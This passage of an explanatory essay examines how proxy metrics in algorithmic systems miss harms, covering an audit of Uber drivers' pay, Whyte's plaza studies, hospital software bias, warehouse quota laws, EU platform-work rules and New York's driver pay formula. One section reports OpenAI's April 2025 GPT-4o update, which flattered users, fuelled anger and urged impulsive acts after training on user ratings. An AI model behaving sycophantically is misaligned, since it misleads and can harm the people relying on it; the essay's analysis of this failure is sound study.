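In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which lets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. Over the following year, drivers' hourly pay by Uber's definition, which excludes waiting time, fell by 3% after inflation, from £37.01 to £35.91. With waiting time included, it fell by 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06, so Uber's definition leaves out most of the decline.

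Uber's share of each fare still averaged 25%, but the median share rose to 29%. Suppose Uber keeps 29% of two £10 fares, 30% of a £12 fare and 45% of a £40 fare, and loses 8% on a £5 fare because it pays the driver more than the passenger paid. The five percentages have a mean of 25% and a median of 29%, but Uber keeps £27 of the £77 passengers paid, which is 35%. The audit found that Uber also took a larger percentage of higher fares on real trips.

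Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some of the claims were "totally false" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). It said that its average weekly share had been stable for several years and that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it. Uber also said that every driver is guaranteed at least the national living wage, according to Global Payroll Association's report on the audit. A stable average is consistent with the audit's mean of 25%, so the two sides don't necessarily disagree on that point. But Uber did not address how much time drivers spend waiting in any of these replies.

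The audit is less convincing about whether dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in Britain, and the 258 in the audit had volunteered, possibly because they already had complaints. Drivers also said that many new drivers had joined, which could have lengthened everyone's wait under any pricing system.

Binns and colleagues also argue that dynamic pricing made it less useful for drivers to know which trips pay well. They trained a model on each year's trips and tested it on later years, using a score in which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The score fell from 0.84 for the model trained on 2021 and tested on 2022 to −54 for the one trained on 2022 and tested on 2023. However, a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, which would be odd if the old patterns had disappeared.

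Pooling data can reveal only what the company has recorded. For a year from February 2022, the field that had previously shown the passenger's fare contained something else, so the audit could not calculate Uber's share for the twelve months before dynamic pricing. The files also don't record whether a driver felt unsafe or missed dinner with the family.

### Watch what people do

From 1961, New York let developers put up bigger buildings if they provided plazas or other public spaces. Developers built the plazas, but many stood nearly empty. In 1970 the writer William H. Whyte set up a small research group, the Street Life Project, to find out why. The group observed 16 plazas and 3 small parks, according to The Marginalian (2013).

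An observer picks some busy places and some quiet ones, and records at set times where people sit and stand and what they are doing. Comparing the counts with the features of each place suggests what draws people. In Whyte's study, plazas with more open space did not attract more people, and often attracted fewer. The amount of space where people could sit was most strongly related to use, according to Project for Public Spaces' *What Holly Whyte's "Social Life" Film Can Teach Us Today*. Whyte's recommendations became part of a 1975 zoning change, according to the introduction to Whyte's *Sitwalls, Ledges & Steps* (2008), and the city began to require adequate seating.

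Observers can easily stop watching too soon, and they cannot see who stays away. Whyte says in his film (transcript on Amara, a subtitling site) that he saw people at one popular plaza sit exactly where the sun fell just after noon. The correlation delighted him but later proved "quite misleading". If he had stopped observing that afternoon, he might have recommended sunlight instead of seats. Planning (2014), a magazine for planners, says that his sample was too small for statistical inference and that he did not control for other differences between the plazas. Popular plazas might have been closer to offices, for example.

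Post-occupancy evaluation applies the same idea to buildings. Some months after people move in, evaluators interview them, watch how they use the rooms, and compare the findings with the design. By then moving a wall may be too expensive, so the findings are often more useful for the next building.

When staff can override a system, their overrides are another record of how it works in practice, provided that they write down their reasons. Suppose bus drivers record 300 unscheduled stops over a winter, 90 of them at a closed stop at the foot of an icy hill. A planner who reads the drivers' reasons would learn about the ice. If the form offers only "traffic", "passenger request" and "other", the planner would learn much less. If managers discipline drivers for unscheduled stops, drivers will no longer report them.

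Overrides can also fail to reveal a problem because the staff can't see it. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could decide whether to enrol patients whose scores were above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9%. The doctors' decisions therefore corrected very little of the problem, and a log of them would have contained only weak evidence of it.

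*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, argues that clinicians can't judge how a system performs across a population because they deal with one patient at a time. Its example is a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked the system against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

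### Let testers' doubts stop a launch

People who try a system before its release may sense that something is wrong without being able to measure it. Their doubts are useful only if someone has the authority to delay the launch because of them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, even though some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and completed the release on 25 April.

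The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the trial with users was a poor test of a model trained partly to please them. The ratings and the trial both measured whether people liked an answer soon after reading it, not whether it was good for them.

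OpenAI said it would start treating problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to test specifically for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release. A sycophancy test should help prevent the same failure, but acting on qualitative evidence matters more for failures that nobody has thought to test for.

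The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over its testers. That is easier to see in hindsight, since none of the testers had explicitly reported sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Suppose a company prepares 40 updates, of which 3 are harmful, and its testers feel uneasy about 2 of the harmful ones and 8 of the others. Blocking every update that worries them would stop two harmful launches, delay eight harmless ones and let one harmful one through. That may well be worthwhile if a delay lasts a week and a harmful launch affects hundreds of millions of people. But OpenAI's account covers a single launch, so it doesn't show how often its testers' unease has been unfounded. A company could find out by recording every doubt before launch and checking later which ones were justified.

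### Somebody has to suspect a gap or be heard

All these methods depend on somebody suspecting a gap, or on people with power listening to those who already know of one. Before Obermeyer and colleagues studied the hospital software, the Society of Actuaries had compared it with nine other widely used algorithms, but judged them by how well they predicted cost. The manufacturers used the same proxy, so the comparison couldn't show that the proxy was the problem.

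A computer could search for gaps that nobody suspects by comparing every group it has data on. But if a hospital records 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are 190 pairs to examine. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about ten of those comparisons would suggest a gap by chance alone. Someone would still have to judge which were worth pursuing, and the search could not include a group the hospital had never recorded.

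Sometimes the people affected already suspect the problem. Before the audit, one Uber driver asked a passenger about the fare and learned that she had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Uber has since banned drivers from asking. The driver had good reason to be suspicious, but could not tell from one trip what Uber was taking from everyone else.

Investigators need less prior suspicion of what an objective leaves out if they ask a random sample of people an open question. The bus operator could telephone 200 of the 2,000 adults who live along the route, whether or not they ride, and ask how they get around. If 20 of the 2,000 had stopped travelling, the calls would reach about two of them, with about a 12% chance of reaching none. The operator could easily dismiss two people out of 200, so it would also have to be willing to give weight to a serious loss that affects few people.

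### A checklist for a new system

Someone who is designing or buying a system could use the methods in this order, since the early steps are cheapest before the design is fixed:

1. Write down what the number stands for and who could lose if it improves. Include people who would disappear from the data, such as passengers who stop travelling.
2. Watch people use the place or do the job at different times of day, and ask them what they do that nobody records.
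3. Choose a second measure from different records. Compare it between groups of people with equal scores, and collect it for a sample if no records exist.
4. Decide who can stop the launch and what kinds of concern are enough. Have testers write down their doubts before they see the metrics.
5. Start small. Ask people about particular outcomes the system chose for them, analyse different kinds of outcome separately, and contact some of those who left.
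6. Let staff explain overrides in their own words without fear of punishment, and have someone who can change the system read the explanations regularly.
7. Give people their own records in a form they can combine, and let them choose some of the measures.
8. Set a date for repeating these checks, and agree in advance what would make you pause the system if things get worse. Choose at least one warning sign that would appear early.

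## Consultation, legal rights and work rules as protection

An employer can learn what its metric leaves out and still keep using it. Amazon's Soteria team asked to extend the pause in discipline for slow work, and senior managers refused. To overcome a refusal like that, workers need either some power over the decision or a rule the employer must follow.

### Consulting workers about a simulated system

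*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) tested consultation in a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms. The experiment simulated an algorithmic management system and altered it in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then had to agree on a design, and they chose one that they thought would keep the firm's productivity gains and improve workers' jobs.

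This is possible when the original design does not account for a problem that workers can see. Suppose software gives an assembly worker a new task every 50 seconds and 12% of the work is faulty. The worker completes 72 tasks an hour, of which about 63 are good. If a new task every 55 seconds cuts the faults to 4%, the worker completes about 65 tasks an hour and about 63 are still good, so the firm loses almost no usable output. But in a simulation, the researcher decides how much a slower pace reduces faults, so people may agree on a design that would work less well in a real factory.

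In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) cite the experiment as showing that consultation preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. Milanez makes a narrower claim about what the participants believed the design would do, and calls for studies with more participants, in other sectors and countries.

German employees can elect a works council, and an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. German managers therefore have a reason to compromise that managers elsewhere may lack. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares how works councils in three German technology companies tried to influence the adoption and use of AI tools. Because all three councils work under the same national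 law, the comparison is less suited to measuring the law's effect than to explaining why some councils have more influence.

Many firms don't consult the people whose work will change. In the OECD's survey of managers, 63% of firms said they consulted workers about algorithmic management, but they mainly consulted managers, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. TUAC also cites Nordic evidence that algorithmic management software does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. That is plausible, though such workplaces may be better in other ways.

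Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining over whether to introduce an automated system and how to design it. They argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about the system only shortly before the company installs it. An employer can consult workers and then go ahead with its plan unchanged, whereas bargaining lets workers withhold their agreement.

Bargaining, however, protects the people who negotiate, whose interests may differ from everyone else's. A union might accept a faster pace in return for higher pay, which would suit a healthy 25-year-old better than a colleague with a bad back. When New York's firefighters' union blocked the plans for extra evening crews, its members kept their shifts, but residents may have waited longer for help.

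### Letting people's models vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) went beyond consulting the people affected and let them build the rule. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that feed people. For each donation, someone must decide whether a short trip matters more than a recipient's need.

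Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared pairs of possible recipients and chose which one should get the donated food. The researchers used the answers to build a model of each person's preferences. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives more points for higher places.

Suppose five models rank a nearby pantry, a shelter and a distant food bank. An option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Two models rank the pantry first, the shelter second and the food bank third. Two rank them in the reverse order, and the fifth ranks the shelter first and the pantry second. The shelter wins with 6 points, against 5 for the pantry and 4 for the food bank, although only one model ranked it first. If only first places counted, the pantry and the food bank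 would have tied.

Lee and colleagues report that participants felt their models represented their beliefs, and that the resulting algorithm distributed food more fairly than the staff had. Building it also exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions. But the models rank recipients by recorded facts, such as distance, local poverty and the time since the last donation. If a pantry's freezer broke this morning, all five models could still rank it first for a delivery of frozen chicken, so a person who can phone the pantry should still be able to override the algorithm.

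The method also needs people willing to spend hours on the rule. That may be realistic for a charity whose donors and volunteers already care about the outcome. It would be harder in a warehouse where many workers leave within a year. An employer would also have to accept a result it might not like.

### Legal limits on warehouse quotas

Legal minimums apply regardless of who takes part in consultation. California's warehouse quota law, in force since January 2022, covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers must tell workers in writing what their quotas are and what happens if they miss them. They can't hold workers to a quota that stops them from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. Workers who think a quota does this can ask for their own recent speed records. A similar law took effect in New York in June 2023.

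Neither law sets a maximum pace. Suppose a worker must handle 2,700 items in nine hours, or 300 an hour. If the worker spends half an hour walking to and from the toilet, the required pace for the rest of the shift rises to about 318 an hour. An inspector would have to decide whether that quota prevents toilet visits or only makes them tiring. A limit on picks per shift, like the one Amazon's Elderwand team proposed, would be easier to check, but someone would have to choose the right limit for each job.

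In June 2024, California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $100 for each of 59,017 violations at warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands, a total of $5.9 million. The commissioner found that Amazon had failed to give workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and again denied having fixed quotas. The commissioner regarded Amazon's comparison of workers with their peers as the kind of undisclosed quota that the law was meant to prevent.

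A target that depends on how fast everyone else works is hard to disclose. If Amazon told workers that last week's slowest 5% handled fewer than 212 items an hour, many would try to stay safely above 212, and next week's cut-off would be higher. Disclosure could therefore speed people up unless the employer also kept the target constant.

The California fines show that a state can enforce the duty to disclose, but not whether the law reduced injuries. Researchers could test this by comparing injury rates before and after the law at independent warehouses with slightly more and slightly fewer than 100 workers, which are otherwise likely to be similar. The state investigation that New York workers won doesn't by itself establish a violation or a change in injuries.

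### Rights to information and human review

Couriers and drivers who work through an app often have no manager to whom they can explain a bad score. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that these workers are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive's transparency duties for algorithms as the EU's first.

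Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that the directive requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems judge them and to consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can also ask for human review of other significant decisions and contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

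EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late countries, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a whistleblower protection law.

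The directive's effects can't be measured yet, but older cases show the problem it addresses. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders who missed shifts, by giving them less access to future ones. The system treated riders who were ill or on strike the same as those who missed a shift without good reason. The company wanted reliable riders but measured attendance, which didn't account for why a rider was absent.

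In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing, so roughly 15% of the workers surveyed had lost access to their work by mistake. Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for Human Rights Watch, use the survey to argue that humans should make such decisions. The survey supports their case, although the workers were describing their own experience and workers in Texas may not be typical of those in Europe. They also report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems, so workers had some legal protection even before the deadline.

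A human reviewer who sees only the score will correct little. A reviewer who has to decide 200 suspensions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is enough to confirm that a rider missed three shifts but perhaps not to read a hospital letter. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, even hospital doctors, who knew far more about each case, corrected very little of their software's bias. Regulators could check whether review works by counting how often reviewers reverse the software's decisions, then having a second person examine a random sample of those they upheld.

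Workers also have to notice a decision before they can use a right to contest it. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Taskrabbit who stay available for months while invitations from clients gradually stop coming. If a cleaner falls from third to fortieth in the search results, she may think demand is low. Nobody has suspended her, so she has no obvious decision to appeal. Workers would find a change like this easier to see if they pooled their records, as the Uber drivers did in Britain.

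Platforms can also put another company between themselves and the worker, a practice that *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) examines in German food delivery. Germany's upper house has suggested requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that a ban on subcontracted labour would help. Without such a rule, a courier may formally have an employer while the platform's app still determines which orders the courier is offered.

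### Extending these rights to ordinary employees

The directive covers only platform work, so it doesn't protect warehouse pickers or bank clerks. Other EU laws give these workers some protection. Pape (2026) explains in *Towards a quality jobs act* that the AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk AI system and to ensure human oversight. The General Data Protection Regulation limits how companies use personal data but doesn't settle which kinds of monitoring are allowed. Aloisi and De Stefano note that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. Some scheduling software falls outside the AI Act because it doesn't meet the definition of AI.

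The European Commission plans to address this in a Quality Jobs Act. Its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) states the aims as making automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. In August 2026, the Commission had not decided whether to propose one law or several, according to Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026). As of 30 November 2026, it had not proposed the Act, and the commissioner responsible, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped it would do so in early December.

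industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, reports that unions want rules based on a "human in control" principle as well as transparency. It also reports a complaint by the union leader Esther Lynch that the European Commission too often avoids clear solutions. Aloisi and De Stefano would require employers to assess a system's risks before and during use, and to suspend it if it does harm. They would also keep the employer responsible when another company supplied the software. According to the OECD, 6% of European firms monitor workers' conversations, compared with 55% of American firms, so a ban on the practice would affect few European employers.

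Employers object that they already have enough rules. BusinessEurope (2026), which represents employers at EU level, lists ten EU laws that already apply to AI at work and argues that more laws would delay AI adoption and hold back productivity. It calls the Platform Work Directive "over-prescriptive" and a poor model for other companies. It would prefer a single guide to the existing requirements, and solutions that employers and workers negotiate for each company. BDA (2026), the German employers' federation, also wants the EU to remove duplicate rules and add no new ones.

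The cost argument is strongest for small firms. If a risk assessment costs €10,000, that is €10 per worker in a firm of 1,000 and €500 in a firm of 20. A size threshold like California's would spare small firms this cost, but it would also leave out their workers. In an EU survey in October 2026, 42% of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies already used AI or algorithmic management, so a high threshold could exclude many workers.

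BusinessEurope also says that job quality in Europe is generally good, and cites a survey in which 86% of workers were satisfied with their working conditions. That overall figure is weak evidence about the minority who work under the software, who report more strain than others. BusinessEurope makes a better point when it says that job quality differs between individuals and is hard to measure. If the EU gave each employer a job-quality score and rewarded high scores, the score would become a proxy objective too.

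### New York's formula for drivers' pay

New York City gave drivers a protective metric, and the companies found a way to improve it without helping them. Uber and Lyft drivers earn nothing while they wait for a passenger, so a minimum rate for each trip doesn't guarantee a decent hourly income. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission therefore adopted a formula in 2018 that also accounts for waiting:

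minimum pay = (0.631 × miles + 0.287 × minutes) / utilisation rate

The rates are in dollars and have risen since. The mileage rate covers the cost of running the car. The per-minute rate of 28.7 cents comes to $17.22 an hour. The utilisation rate is the share of drivers' time on the app spent with a passenger. The commission set it at 58% for the whole industry.

For a trip of 7.5 miles that takes 30 minutes, the top line is $13.34, and dividing it by 0.58 gives $23.00. If drivers spent more time waiting and the commission lowered the rate to 50%, companies would have to pay $26.69 for the same trip. This would give companies a reason not to put too many drivers on the road, because idle drivers would make every trip more expensive.

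The city meant the utilisation rate to show how much of a driver's working day was paid. But it counts waiting time only while the driver is logged in. In 2024, Uber and Lyft began locking drivers out of their apps when demand was low, sometimes in the middle of a shift. The drivers still had to wait, often in the car, but the rate no longer included that time.

Suppose 100 drivers are each available for ten hours and carry passengers for 530 of the 1,000 hours in total. Their utilisation rate is 53%. The company then locks them out for 86 of the hours when they would have been waiting:

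| | No lockouts | With lockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with passengers | 530 | 530 |
| Hours logged in | 1,000 | 914 |
| Utilisation rate | 53% | 58% |
| Minimum for the 30-minute trip | $25.17 | $23.00 |
| Time pay per hour logged in | $17.22 | $17.22 |
| Time pay per hour available | $17.22 | $15.74 |

The table is calculated as if the commission set the rate in the formula to match the one it measures. The drivers carry the same passengers in both columns and on paper earn the same amount per hour, but with lockouts they lose $1.48 for each hour they are available. In practice, the commission didn't adjust the rate every time the measured rate moved, so a lockout helped the companies avoid a later pay increase rather than cutting the pay for that day's trips.

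Uber blamed the city's pay rule for the lockouts. The claim had some merit, because the formula was meant to make companies limit idle drivers, and a lockout does that. The city had also issued thousands of new licences for electric cars from late 2023, so more drivers were competing for passengers. Platforms in general argue that drivers value choosing when to work. A company that has to pay for waiting time can't easily let everyone log in at any hour, so drivers may have to give up some of that freedom for steadier pay.

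But the companies could have recruited fewer drivers, which would have reduced waiting time for those already working. Instead, they used lockouts, which kept a large pool of drivers for busy hours and moved the cost of quiet hours back to the drivers. Someone who had rented a car for the week still had to pay for it while locked out of the app.

In June 2025 the commission raised minimum pay by 5% and restricted lockouts without notice, but time spent locked out still doesn't count as waiting time. Notice helps a driver who can stay at home or take another job for the afternoon, but it is less help to one who has already paid for the car and has no other work.

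The commission could instead count the time drivers spend locked out of the app after trying to log in. In the example, adding back the 86 hours would return the utilisation rate to 53%. Drivers could then raise their own pay by trying to log in from home, so the commission would have to check where they were, perhaps by counting only attempts from a car that had carried a passenger in the past hour. That rule would miss drivers whom the app had shut out since the morning.
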